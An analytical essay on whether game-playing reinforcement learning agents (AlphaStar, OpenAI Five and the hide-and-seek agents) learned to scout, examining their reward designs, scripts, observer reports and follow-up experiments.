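OpenAI subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so that a gain for one team was always a loss for the other. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so strong that later events would otherwise dominate training. An Aegis taken after 20 minutes therefore brought a reward of 1.8, while a win always brought 5.

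This list includes no reward for seeing an enemy, uncovering the map or placing a ward. OpenAI Five's network did receive information about all three. Its input divided the map into 100 squares and gave, for each square, the fraction its team could see and the number of known wards each team had there.

Scouting could still increase the shaped reward well before the end of the game. If a ward reveals an ambush and a hero escapes, the hero avoids the penalty of 1 for dying, and the enemy team gains no gold or experience from a kill. If the ward reveals a lone enemy, the team may kill it and get gold. Training could therefore reinforce placing wards even in a game the team lost. OpenAI Five may have learned to scout because scouting led to gold and fewer deaths, with only an indirect connection to winning.

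OpenAI Five may also have been rewarded for destroying enemy wards. Berner and colleagues do not state whether heroes gained gold for this in the version of Dota 2 they used. If heroes did, the general reward for gold would have made a bounty of 100 gold worth 0.6 at the start of the game. This would have rewarded OpenAI Five for removing its opponents' vision, and perhaps for searching for their wards, but not for placing its own.

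### Penalties that could discourage scouting

A hero that walks into the fog alone risks the penalty for dying, and the penalty for leaving its lane could deter it even more. Lanes are the three main paths between the bases. The designers noticed at one stage that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane, so they began assigning each hero at random to one or more lanes in training games and penalising it for going elsewhere.

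The size of this penalty depended on "team spirit", a number τ that set how much the heroes shared their rewards:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned itself, ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, and rᵢ is the reward the hero finally received. OpenAI Five began training with τ at 0.3. If one hero left its lane while the others stayed in theirs, each second outside reduced its reward by 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.114. Before the adjustment for game time, 44 seconds outside the lane therefore cancelled out the reward for a win. By the end of training τ was 1, so the heroes shared the penalty equally, and cancelling out the reward for a win took 167 seconds.

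The penalty for leaving an assigned lane could have made early agents reluctant to roam, and so to scout. But the network also received the lane assignment as an input, so it could learn to stay in a lane only when the assignment required it. The finished agent moved between lanes more than human players do, which suggests that any such reluctance did not last. In a comparison run, assigning lanes did little to improve training.

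### A shaped reward is not the same as winning

A shaped reward can, in principle, make learning faster without changing which way of playing is best. The known method is to give every situation s a value Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the agent only for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better situation and loses the same amount, apart from discounting, when it moves back, so it gains nothing by collecting these rewards for their own sake. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on this method but note that its guarantee does not apply to their version. For example, a hero kept its reward for gaining gold even after it lost the gold.

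While investigating a failed change to OpenAI Five's network, a team member found that setting 128 of its parameters to zero raised its win rate to about 55% against the unchanged version. The shaped reward stayed about the same, which the team believed was why training had missed the improvement. Training maximised the shaped reward, which did not always rise with wins, so OpenAI Five's behaviour cannot be attributed simply to the reward for winning.

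### The script that bought wards

OpenAI initially banned warding in OpenAI Five's games, but lifted the ban when it announced the rules for its August 2018 benchmark match. It kept a ban on Scan, an ability that checks part of the map for enemy heroes. A network diagram from the same month (OpenAI, 2018) already has separate outputs for a ward's two coordinates.

In the final version, the policy placed each ward at one of 81 positions on a grid. Berner and colleagues gave ward placement its own output because heroes rarely placed wards. They had found with teleporting, another rare action, that a shared output would learn mainly from the more common actions. The separate output made it easier to learn where to put a ward but did not indicate which places were good.

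A script controlled which heroes bought wards. Human teams usually leave this to the heroes who will end the game with the least money, and the designers copied this custom. They trained a small additional network to predict how each hero would rank in its team by total resources at the end of the game, and the script used these predictions to choose the buyers.

The script made scouting much easier to learn. An agent that has to buy its own wards may give up on them before it learns to use them, but OpenAI Five received wards regardless and had only to learn that placing them was better than keeping them. Because it never had to weigh the gold against the information, its use of wards shows less than a human player's does about how much gold it would spend on information. Placing a ward still took time and put the hero that walked to the spot at risk.

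The designers also sometimes altered OpenAI Five's scripted item purchases during training, using statistics on what people buy for each hero. This was meant to prepare the system for opponents with unusual items. The paper describes this as the only use of data from human games. The statistics affected which items the heroes carried but gave the policy no examples of how to use them.

According to the project's list of changes, the designers removed some "cheating" observations on 18 August 2018, about seven weeks into the training run. An agent that can see what should be hidden has less reason to scout. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final environment. It won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so the earlier observations were not necessary for strong play. But Rerun used the same kind of shaped reward and the same scripts,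 so it does not resolve the other doubts.

### OpenAI Five trained on results alone

Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run that rewarded the agent only for the game's result, removing the rewards for gold and towers and the penalties for dying and leaving a lane. They lengthened the time over which the agent took future rewards into account from 180 seconds to one hour. This meant that a win 20 minutes away counted for about 70% of its value, when it would have counted for about 0.2% with the shorter setting.

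The agent trained on results alone learned to play surprisingly well. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. A hand-coded bot that could beat beginners scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that defeated the world champions scored 254. The agent trained on results alone learned much more slowly than one with the shaped reward and played less effectively early in the game, but it coordinated its heroes well in later fights.

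Of the OpenAI Five and AlphaStar runs that reached a reasonable level of play, this one comes closest to a test of scouting learned from results alone. The agent had no human games to copy and no reward except the result. But the paper does not describe how the agent used wards. Data on how many it placed, and where, would have been useful evidence, especially alongside the same data for an agent with the shaped reward.

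Even if this agent placed few wards, that would not prove that a reward for winning is insufficient. The run was small, and its rating of 155 is about 12 steps below the champions' level, where each step is a gap at which the stronger team wins 80% of games. Knowing where the enemy is also has less value for a team that has not yet learned how to respond. The run shows that agents can learn complicated team play in Dota 2 from the result alone, which makes it more plausible that they could learn to use wards the same way.

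### Hide-and-seek rewards seeing directly

Baker and colleagues rewarded the hide-and-seek agents at every step of the game, depending on who was in view. Each seeker received +1 if any seeker could see a hider and −1 if all the hiders were hidden. The hiders received the reverse, and neither team received a separate reward for winning.

A hide-and-seek game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent earned rewards, which gave the hiders time to prepare. If the seekers found a hider after 20 of the remaining 144 steps and kept it in view, they each earned 124 − 20 = 104 points. If they needed 60 steps, they each earned 84 − 60 = 24, so every step saved in the search was worth 2 points.

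Hide-and-seek is a well-known example of complex behaviour from a simple reward. Baker and colleagues write that their agents had no direct incentive to explore or to use objects. This is true of the boxes and ramps, but the seekers were rewarded for seeing hiders, so they did not learn to look for them without a reward for it. The steps before the first sighting brought no reward, but the seekers did not need to use what they saw to achieve a further goal, as a StarCraft player does after scouting.

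The hiders are a better place to look for unrewarded scouting, because they earned nothing for seeing a seeker. Knowing where the seekers were could help them, but a hider that came out to look risked being seen, and its whole team lost a point for each step in which it was seen. Agents on both sides also got some information without looking, from 30 sensors around each agent that measured the distance to nearby surfaces.

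The only other reward in the main game was a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the playing area. The agents had no human examples, and no script chose their actions. As in AlphaStar, the critic received information the agents couldn't see, which helped training without changing the reward. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agents could see, the agents never got beyond the stage at which seekers use ramps with the same amount of computation.

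A less familiar version of the game, called "food protection", removed the reward for seeing. Seekers earned +3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. In an example game that Baker and colleagues illustrate, the hiders used the preparation time to find the seekers, push them into a corner and trap them there with boxes. Finding the seekers helped the hiders' score only by saving food. This is closer to unrewarded scouting than anything the seekers did in the main game. However, the hiders had to reach the seekers to push them, so they would have made much the same journey if they had already known where the seekers were. The room also had no inner walls, so the hiders may have needed to do little more than turn around to find them.

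### Verdicts

In the table, "scripts" means hand-written rules that chose some of the agent's actions. The verdicts are about where the agents' scouting could have come from, not how well they scouted.

| System | Result reward | Other rewards | Human data | Scripts | Verdict on scouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, final version | +1, 0 or −1, undiscounted | Matching a human build order and set of units and buildings | 971,000 replays, and a continuing penalty for departing from human play | None | No reward for it, but imitation could have supplied it |
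| AlphaStar, version that beat TLO and MaNa | Beating assigned competitors | Varied by agent, such as building more of one unit | Human replays at the start | None reported | As above, with less certainty about the rewards |
| OpenAI Five | +5 for a win | Gold, experience, buildings, health and others; penalties for dying and leaving a lane | Item statistics only | Purchases, including wards; abilities; courier | The script bought wards; the policy learned to place them, possibly for the sake of gold and survival |
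| OpenAI Five, trained on results alone | Win or loss | None | As above | As above | A fairly clean test, but with no report on wards |
| Hide-and-seek, seekers | +1 or −1 at each step, depending on whether a hider is in view | −10 for leaving the area | None | None | Direct reward for seeing |
| Hide-and-seek, hiders | The reverse | −10 for leaving the area | None | None | No reward for looking, and a risk in doing so |
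| Food protection, hiders | −3 for each piece of food lost | −1 for going near the walls | None | None | No reward for finding the seekers, but the hiders also had to reach them |

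## What expert observers saw in the games of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Neither AlphaStar nor OpenAI Five was rewarded for scouting. The main evidence of whether they scouted, and how well, is what people saw in their games. Professionals, AlphaStar's own designers and many strong amateurs commented on its games, and they disagreed about whether it scouted at all.

### Approaching armies and hidden buildings

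The disagreement was partly about what "scouting" means. StarCraft players usually mean inspecting the opponent's buildings. A building shows which units the opponent will be able to make, so a player who finds it early has time to prepare a counter. A player who first sees an army already crossing the map knows exactly what is coming but has much less time to respond.

In November 2019, just after the paper on the final version appeared, one critic wrote on a discussion forum that AlphaStar had a few solid builds for each race and rarely chose between strategies based on what it had scouted. Another commentator agreed but thought that outsiders might misunderstand this. In the replays this commentator had watched, AlphaStar noticed incoming attacks, checked which units were in them and sent suitable defenders, but it did not seem to look for a particular building and then change its plans.

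To catch an approaching army, an agent needs a unit in a useful place and a quick response, and the result of the fight follows soon afterwards. To benefit from inspecting buildings, though, it has to send a unit before there is any sign of danger, remember what the unit saw, and change what it builds for the next few minutes. It is much harder for training to connect that trip with a win. Good defensive reactions are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to scout in the sense that players mean.

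### What the designers and opponents reported

The AlphaStar team answered questions from the public in January 2019, together with TLO and MaNa, the two professionals AlphaStar had beaten. Someone asked whether the agents could change their mix of units in response to what they scouted. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, replied that many of them were highly reactive and switched their units significantly depending on what they observed. TLO, however, said that unit composition had seemed a weakness during the games and still looked like one after he and MaNa had watched all ten replays. MaNa thought the agents' worst trait was their tendency to stay with basic units.

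Silver knew the whole league, whereas the professionals had seen ten games, so both accounts may be accurate. The match format also made adaptation hard to judge. DeepMind drew agents from the league without replacement, so MaNa faced a different one in each game. Viewers saw a new army every time and could easily credit AlphaStar with flexibility when each agent was only following its own plan.

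Vinyals reported that AlphaStar's agents sometimes started a building and cancelled it when the opponent scouted it, though he said it was hard to know why. They may have learned the value of keeping a plan secret, or they may have cancelled the building only because they expected to lose it. In either case, the behaviour concerns the opponent's scouting rather than AlphaStar's.

MaNa's own scouting shows that information can mislead a player who does not know the opponent. Early in one game he saw many gateways, the buildings that produce basic Protoss soldiers, and little sign of advanced technology. Against a human this would usually mean an all-out attack, so he put too many resources into defence and neglected his economy. But AlphaStar never fully committed to an attack and always kept an economy to fall back on. MaNa concluded that its biggest advantage had been his lack of information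 about it.

### The Pylon Show

The best-known evidence that AlphaStar inspected buildings comes from the Pylon Show, a StarCraft talk show on which Vinyals and TLO discussed the final version. franzji (2019) linked to the video on a StarCraft forum on 3 November, and another user, CyanApple, noted that the two guests came on after about 22 minutes. The link leads to the video site of BlizzCon, the StarCraft publisher's convention, which ran on 1 and 2 November (Digital Trends, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*, 2019).

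The commentator who had not seen AlphaStar inspect buildings withdrew that claim after watching the programme. According to the commentator, Vinyals and TLO showed AlphaStar checking for a lair, an upgrade to the main Zerg building that unlocks more advanced units. They mentioned other buildings it looked for, and showed it trying to hide a dark shrine, which lets a Protoss player make invisible units. They also said that AlphaStar was clearly worse at scouting than at other things, and that this held back the rest of its play.

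A later forum comment, perhaps by the same person, adds that AlphaStar looked for only a few kinds of building and appeared to change what it did based on what it found. This apparent change in behaviour is the most important detail, because an agent that merely copies human scouting trips need not respond to what it sees. It is also the least well supported, since the comment gives no example of such a change and misdates the programme to December.

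Another viewer, CyanApple, reported that TLO had described AlphaStar as more patient than before. heqat, a third user in the thread where franzji posted, complained that the programme had been all about how great AlphaStar was and that the team should say more about its limitations. That complaint fits poorly with the report that the guests openly discussed AlphaStar's bad scouting, although an annoyed viewer could have missed a short remark.

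The lair check, the search for other buildings, the response to them and the guests' low opinion of AlphaStar's scouting are therefore all known only from forum reports. The report of the lair check is fairly credible, because the viewer had argued the opposite about an hour before the broadcast. The final AlphaStar probably did inspect some buildings, but for a narrower range of threats and with less effect than strong human players. This supports the critics' view that its scouting was weak, but not any claim that it never scouted. However, AlphaStar could have learned to check for a lair from replays of human games, since human players do so as a standard precaution.

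To test AlphaStar against varied opponents, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 separate agents to follow hand-picked strategies, such as a rush with cannons or early flying units, and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better against them as training went on. They could have improved by recognising each strategy and countering it, or by finding a way of playing that is safe against most of them. The test measured only the results, which fit either explanation.

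### MaNa's win and the limits of attention

After losing five games, MaNa won a live game in January 2019 against a prototype that had to move a camera around the map. DeepMind had trained the prototype for just seven days, but it was rated almost as high as the version without a camera. The news article *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* attributes MaNa's victory to careful scouting and a powerful army of Immortals, armoured units that are strong against the Stalkers AlphaStar was massing.

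Spectators also noticed how AlphaStar responded when MaNa raided the edge of its base with Immortals carried in a warp prism, a flying transport. Whenever defenders came, the transport retreated into the fog. AlphaStar turned its whole army around each time, even though it had the stronger force at first and could have attacked. It also kept building Oracles, which cannot shoot at aircraft, when a single Phoenix could have chased the transport away. MaNa used the time to assemble the army that won the game.

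On this account, AlphaStar saw the threat but responded badly to it, reacting to each appearance of the transport much as it had to the last. Silver would not say whether the camera, the shorter training or the different training opponents had caused the weakness. TLO's comments make the camera a less likely cause, because he said the agents he had seen commonly pulled back too many units against small raids.

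In the ten earlier games, the agents had no camera, but DeepMind found that they "switched context" about 30 times a minute, similar to TLO and MaNa. This is one of the few published figures on where the agents directed their attention. Without a camera to move, switching context presumably meant acting in a different part of the map, so the agents divided their work among several places, as people do. The figure does not measure scouting, because switching between two of their own bases would count as much as switching to a scout.

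TLO wrote in a statement published by Vinyals and colleagues that the final version, which did have a camera, did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. He was a co-author of the paper and had advised the team on fairness, so he knew the agent unusually well but was not a neutral observer. The agent could also react slowly regardless of its scouting, because it decided in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds. If it missed a raid, it might have failed to post a lookout, had its camera elsewhere or not yet taken its next look.

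AlphaStar needed less scouting than a human in one respect. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Vinyals said that people may overlook a unit in the corner of the screen, while the agent receives it as data and can keep it in memory. The same applies to invisible units, which human players see only as a faint shimmer. AlphaStar got a clear signal that something was there, though it still needed a detector before it could attack. An agent that learns more from each glimpse can gather the same information in fewer trips, so a low number of scouts would not necessarily mean that it neglected information.

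### Surplus workers as insurance

AlphaStar also built more workers than human players thought useful. A base normally has 16 workers on its minerals, and each one beyond that brings in less. In the fourth game against MaNa, a viewer counted 17 workers on the minerals at one base and 19 at the other, and AlphaStar kept its total at 48 for almost two minutes. DeepMind described overfilling a base with workers as a way to gain economic strength, which agents in the league learned after they had abandoned riskier early attacks.

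Some viewers suggested that the extra workers were insurance against early raids, which often aim to kill workers. A player with a few to spare can lose some and still mine at full speed. Spare workers partly substitute for scouting because they help whether or not the player sees the raid coming.

In the invented StarCraft case from earlier, 20% of opponents rush, the standard build wins 48% of games without scouting, and scouting raises this to 56%. Suppose that extra workers reduce the standard build's win rate against standard opponents from 55% to 54%, but raise it against rushes from 20% to 45%. An agent that builds them and never scouts wins 0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 45 = 52.2% of its games. Scouting and then choosing the right build still wins 56%, so the gain from scouting drops from 8 points to 3.8. If scouting used slightly more resources, or the agent responded less reliably to what it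 saw, it would do better to build the extra workers and not scout.

Professionals did not settle whether AlphaStar was right to build extra workers. MaNa copied the idea in the game he won and said it had worked well there, but he could not yet tell whether it was good in general, because a recent update had changed how players can scout when both are Protoss. This suggests that he, too, linked the number of workers to the available information. Nearly two years later, a fan who had followed 1,003 games in a leading Korean tournament knew of none in which a professional had built extra workers purely as protection against raids.

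The insurance theory is still a guess about why the habit of building extra workers survived training. The extra workers also bring in some minerals, and a player can move them to a new base as soon as it is finished. An agent retrained without fog should build fewer of them if they were mainly a substitute for information, but about as many if they were mainly an investment in growth.

### What AlphaStar may have copied

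Since AlphaStar began by imitating people, the most useful comparison is between the agent that had only imitated and the final one. If the final agent scouted more, at better times or with more effect, reinforcement learning must have changed the inherited habit. Vinyals and colleagues tested both against human players online:

| Race | Rating after imitation only | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 |
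| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 |

The researchers also compared which units the two Protoss agents built when playing against themselves. The imitating agent could build every unit in the game, and its choices varied a lot from game to game. Neither comparison shows where the units went or what they saw. Better fighting and a better economy could explain the whole difference in ratings without any change in scouting.

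Some of what AlphaStar copied clearly had little use. Vinyals said in the January question session that the agents repeated commands needlessly and flicked the camera about early in the game, and he thought this might come from imitating human players, who do it partly to warm up their hands. The rapid camera movements may therefore have been only a copied habit, even though they look to a spectator like an effort to keep track of the game.

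In a similar case, a viewer of the final version's replays noticed that AlphaStar often destroyed small plates on the ground outside its base. People do this to avoid clicking on the plates by mistake in a later battle, the viewer explained, a danger that hardly exists for an agent without a mouse. The habit seldom lost a game, so training did little to discourage it. Sending one worker to scout early also takes few resources, and that habit could have persisted in the same way even if AlphaStar made little use of what the worker saw.

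### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five did not learn by imitating people, so any skill it had with wards is more interesting. But there is little record of what observers saw. Its public matches with wards began with the August 2018 benchmark, where it beat a team of commentators and former professionals. Later that month it lost two games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship, and in April 2019 it beat OG. Berner and colleagues summarised what human players said about its style over this period, but their summary does not mention where it put its wards, how it dealt with invisible heroes or how cautiously it entered the fog.

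The comments they did report bear only indirectly on scouting. OpenAI Five was willing to attack with a badly wounded hero, and seemed to judge well when the risk was worth taking. Such an attack is safer if no other enemy is nearby, so this might equally reflect a good sense of where the unseen heroes were or accurate calculation about the visible ones. OpenAI Five also used items and powerful abilities more readily than human players, who tend to save them for a better opportunity. It is unclear from the summary whether this included wards, which are also items. Berner and colleagues warned that the style was difficult to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward had probably influenced it.

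The network's inputs make its behaviour easier to interpret. The heroes share their vision, so a ward planted by one helps the other four at once, wherever they are. The inputs also included how much of each map square the team could see, so the network could learn a simple rule, such as planting wards near important squares with low visibility, without having to infer which areas its team couldn't see.

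Another useful input to the network was the time since each enemy hero was last seen. A hero that vanished two seconds ago is usually still close, while one that has been missing for a minute could be almost anywhere. Human teams track this from memory and warn each other when an enemy disappears. OpenAI Five received the time directly and only had to learn how to respond to it. If recorded games showed its heroes holding back more the longer several enemies had been missing, that would be good evidence that it used this information.

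These inputs can easily mislead a spectator. A hero that suddenly retreats from an empty-looking path may seem to have guessed at an ambush when in fact a ward on the far side of the map has just revealed the attackers. But an ordinary observer ward does not reveal invisible heroes, so a square can count as fully visible while an enemy stands in it. Because a script chose the purchases, buying an item that detects invisible heroes would not show that the policy had understood the danger.

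Placing a ward also does not clearly show that OpenAI Five was scouting. Each type of ward that the script bought took up space in a hero's inventory, so the hero may have placed wards partly to make room. Stronger evidence would be how often OpenAI Five placed wards where enemies later passed, how often it did so before entering those areas, and how both figures compared with those of the human team in the same game.

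### Selected games and imagined motives

Much of the debate about AlphaStar focused on a few striking games. Vinyals and TLO presumably chose their examples for the Pylon Show in advance. In the thread with franzji's post, a sceptic called BronzeKnee pointed readers to the longest Terran game against a Zerg player, in which AlphaStar supposedly walked into the same kind of trap repeatedly. CyanApple wanted commentators to identify each replay they showed so that viewers could track which games had been covered. A real example of good scouting or a foolish blunder is little evidence of how often either happens.

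Even experienced observers can misjudge how often an agent wins. The critic who found AlphaStar unresponsive also argued that its Protoss and Terran agents were weaker against human Zerg players than against the other races, because the league's own Zerg agents relied too much on early attacks. This explanation is plausible, since agents learn to prepare only for what they meet in training, but the final ranked games reported by Vinyals and colleagues show no sign of the weakness. In those games, the two agents won 20 of 27 against Zerg players and 23 of 33 against the others. These samples are small, however, and the critic had also been following earlier games.

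Observers also disagreed about how to explain AlphaStar's play. In a comment under *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one fan rejected the complaint that AlphaStar had failed to check for dark templars, which are invisible Protoss units, because the fan believed it "knew" none were coming. The fan also thought a pylon that AlphaStar built in TLO's base was a deliberate decoy, meant to keep TLO's units busy so that they would not scout elsewhere. Another user replied that this gave AlphaStar too much credit.

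Such an argument is hard to settle from a replay. Viewers can see both sides of the map, so they know there were no dark templars, and an agent that was merely lucky can look well informed. AlphaStar may also have skipped the check because it was rarely useful. Quick dark templar attacks were popular early in its league, but DeepMind reported that the agents later gave them up. An agent trained mostly against opponents who no longer used these attacks could learn to ignore the risk without inferring anything about the current game.

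Counting scouting behaviour across many games would help more than further discussion of single moves. Vinyals and colleagues released the replays of AlphaStar's online games, including 90 by the imitating agent and 90 by the final one. For each game, a researcher could record when a unit first entered the enemy base, whether it saw a building that calls for a special defence, and whether AlphaStar built that defence soon afterwards. With 90 games per agent, a difference of about 15 percentage points in how often they scouted would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the matchmaking system gave the final agent much stronger opponents, who hide their plans better and kill scouts more quickly, so a fair comparison would require both agents to play the same opponents.

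## The hide-and-seek experiment

Most of the evidence about scouting by AlphaStar and OpenAI Five comes from what people noticed in their games. The hide-and-seek agents' behaviour is better documented because Baker and colleagues measured it throughout training, but most of their measurements are about boxes and ramps rather than scouting.

The agents play in a square arena with a random layout of fixed walls and rooms, two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. An agent can move, turn, grab an object in front of it and lock the object in place so that only its own team can unlock it. It sees only what is in front of it and not blocked from view. Each game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move during the first 96, the preparation phase. Baker and colleagues ran the main training three times and averaged the results.

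### Six stages of strategy

| Strategy | Total episodes before it appeared | Effect on the reward | Steps that earned nothing themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Early in training | Seekers keep hiders in view, hiders get out of view | Few |
| Building forts | 25 million | Hides the hiders | Moving boxes together and locking them |
| Using ramps | 100 million | Brings hiders into view | Dragging a ramp to the fort and climbing it |
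| Defending against ramps | 110 million | Keeps the hiders hidden | Taking ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them |
| Riding on boxes | 380 million | Brings hiders into view | Taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and riding it to the fort |
| Locking the boxes | 458 million | Keeps the hiders hidden | Locking every spare box before building |

The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The others are approximate totals from Baker and colleagues, who also state that agents in the standard setup took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours, to learn to defend against ramps.

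Since the reward depends only on whether a seeker can see a hider, running and chasing affect it almost at once, but the later strategies need long preparation. While a seeker fetches a ramp, the hiders are usually safe in their fort, and the seekers lose a point at every step. A hider that locks a ramp at the start of the preparation phase waits up to 96 steps before anyone can earn a point. The discount factor was 0.998 per step, so a point 96 steps away kept about 83% of its value.

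Moving ramps and locking boxes are therefore good examples of instrumental behaviour, and they show that agents can learn a step that takes effort and brings no reward until much later. Scouting requires the same kind of learning, but it helps only if the agent chooses differently because of what the scout saw, while moving a ramp helps by changing what is physically possible.

The hiders lock the ramps while the seekers are still unable to move, so this defence cannot depend on anything they find out from watching their current opponents. They have learned from millions of earlier games that seekers use ramps. Larger teams also shared the work, with teams of two locking 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider and teams of three locking 36% more. Teams of one or two still often ran out of time to lock every box, which is probably why the hiders' average reward kept falling after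 they had learned to defend themselves this way.

Baker and colleagues also tested whether a second reward would change where hiders built. They put food in the middle of the arena and let hiders eat it only while the whole team was hidden. The hiders learned to build their fort around the food. In a harder version, each piece of food eaten was replaced by another elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were a fifth as long as the arena's, the hiders built a fort big enough to enclose it. When they were a quarter as long, building a fort that large was too difficult to learn, so the hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

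### The same strategies with nothing hidden

In hide-and-seek, a seeker scores by seeing a hider. Even if it knows exactly where a hider is, it still has to get past any wall between them to earn a point.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a small version of the game with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Every agent receives the positions of all agents and objects at all times, yet training still produced four stages of strategy. This can happen because knowing where a hider is differs from seeing it. At least some of the original experiment's progression therefore doesn't require hidden information. The game was much simpler than the original and the training method was different, so hidden information could still have affected the original's later stages.

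Seekers in the original game can use tools to gain a line of sight, and hiders can use them to block one. Neither use is evidence that an agent learned to seek information as a means to another goal.

### Who searches for what

Seekers are rewarded for seeing hiders, but they must search before they first see one, and turning around or checking another room is a means to that reward. In captions to their example games, Baker and colleagues write that seekers "chase and search for hiders". Quanta Magazine describes seekers riding around on boxes to search, with the added advantage of seeing over walls. In Baker and colleagues' illustrated example, however, the seeker rides straight to the edge of the fort and jumps in, which looks more like breaking in than searching.

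These descriptions are plausible, but the published statistics don't measure searching. They cover how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, but not how long seekers took to find the first hider or whether seekers avoided rooms they had already checked. A seeker that wandered at random would also find hiders sometimes, so showing that seekers had learned to search well would require comparing them with one that moves just as much but ignores what it has already seen.

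Nothing rewards hiders for looking for seekers, and Baker and colleagues describe them doing so only in the food protection game, where hiders trapped the seekers in a corner. The same kind of trap appeared with several versions of the penalty for going near the walls. It took about 70 billion steps of experience in the standard version, half as many without the penalty, and twice as many when the penalty applied throughout the game.

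In the main game, hiders probably had little reason to look for the seekers. A good fort works wherever the seekers are, so knowing their positions would rarely change what a hider should do. Like AlphaStar's surplus workers, a fort is a form of insurance. It also blocks the view in both directions, so the hiders inside can't see the seekers.

Hiders had a much better reason to search for boxes and ramps, which walls could also hide from them. A team had to find every ramp and box before it could lock them all, but it earned no reward for finding them. *SRL* (2023), which presents a system for large-scale training, shows how much this search can matter. The system reproduced the first four stages with the same environment, network and training settings, up to five times faster than the original. A second experiment doubled the arena's area but kept the games the same length, so agents had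 to search more space for objects in the same time. With the same computing power, training took almost twice as long to reach the stage at which hiders lock the ramps.

The larger arena offers the best candidate for unrewarded searching in the main game, although the search would be for useful objects, not an opponent's plans. The extra training time does not prove that the agents learned to search, because they also had to carry things farther. As in the food protection game, a hider would have to travel to each object even if it already knew the object's location. Evidence of searching would have to come from detours, such as looking into an empty room. The developers reported the number of locked ramps, but not the agents' routes.

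### How much depended on the conditions

The agents' progress through the six stages depended on the scale of training as well as the rules. In the standard training, each update to the network used a batch of 64,000 pieces of experience, each ten steps long. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more experience to learn the defence against ramps. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never learned it in the number of episodes that OpenAI allowed. Someone who saw only one of those smaller runs might have concluded that a reward for hiding could not produce such behaviour.

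Variety between games also mattered. With randomly placed inner walls, all six stages appeared even when each side had one agent and every game had seven boxes of fixed shapes. Without inner walls, full teams went through four stages and single agents only two. In most of the two-stage runs, the hiders ran away and carried boxes as shields. This fits the earlier calculation that a varied pool of opponents can make scouting worthwhile, but it is a different effect, because Baker and colleagues counted stages of tool use. Randomness may have helped simply because agents came across useful arrangements of objects more often.

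An early version of the arena had no boundary. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. Because this worked every time, hiders had no need to build forts, let alone find out what the seekers were doing. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

Later versions of the game gave the agents more help. In *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023) trained flying agents that learned to chase and to block doors and windows. The researchers rewarded hiders for closing openings and raised the difficulty in steps. They also gave seekers a signal that grew stronger as they faced a hider and came closer to it. Over time, the seekers explored random paths less and used the hider's location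 to take the shortest route. This change would be expected in agents that no longer have to search, but Kamal and colleagues did not train seekers without the signal for comparison.

In *AgentGarten* (2026), one hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained AI model, saw the arena only through first-person images and moved by writing short programs. After each round of five games, they reviewed their attempts and wrote notes for the next round. Hiders had built a shelter by the fourth round, and seekers had used a ramp to cross walls by the tenth. *AgentGarten* cautions against comparing these results directly with the millions of episodes in the 2019 experiment, because the model had already learned about objects and tools in pretraining. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what a reward for hiding or seeking produces on its own. Like AlphaStar, the agents may have started with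 human knowledge of how to look for an opponent.

### Comparison with curiosity

Baker and colleagues trained the comparison agents that earned only an information reward with two methods. In the count-based method, an agent earned 0.1/√n for reaching a state for the nth time, so the first visit earned 0.1 and the hundredth 0.01. The second method, random network distillation, trains one network to predict the output of another, whose parameters are random and never change. The agent earns more when the predictions are poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. When both methods used everything the agents could observe, agents and boxes moved slightly more with random network distillation than with counting.

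The researchers started everything in one quarter of the arena, which gave the curious agents an advantage because they could gain reward by exploring the rest. Even so, OpenAI describes these agents as moving objects around without apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

This comparison supports the claim that competition produces more recognisably useful behaviour than a general reward for novelty. It is weaker evidence about information-gathering, because the measure was how far agents and boxes moved. An agent could learn a great deal by standing in a doorway and turning around, yet score close to zero. The researchers also did not test an agent with both rewards, so the experiment does not show whether a novelty reward would add anything to what agents learn through competition.

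### What the agents remembered

To find out what the hide-and-seek agents had learned beyond the game, Baker and colleagues compared them with agents trained on counts and with untrained networks on five new tasks. All three could learn further in four of the tasks. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both of the others on three of the five.

Two of those three tasks involve hidden information. In "lock and return", the agent had to find a box somewhere in six connected rooms, lock it and return to where it started. In "sequential lock", it had to lock four boxes in an order it could discover only by trying, because a box would not lock out of turn. Both tasks rewarded the agent for getting closer to its target, even when the target was out of sight, so part of the searching was rewarded. The third task was to place boxes on marked sites. On the remaining manipulation task,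 building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents reached the same final reward as untrained networks but learned a little more slowly.

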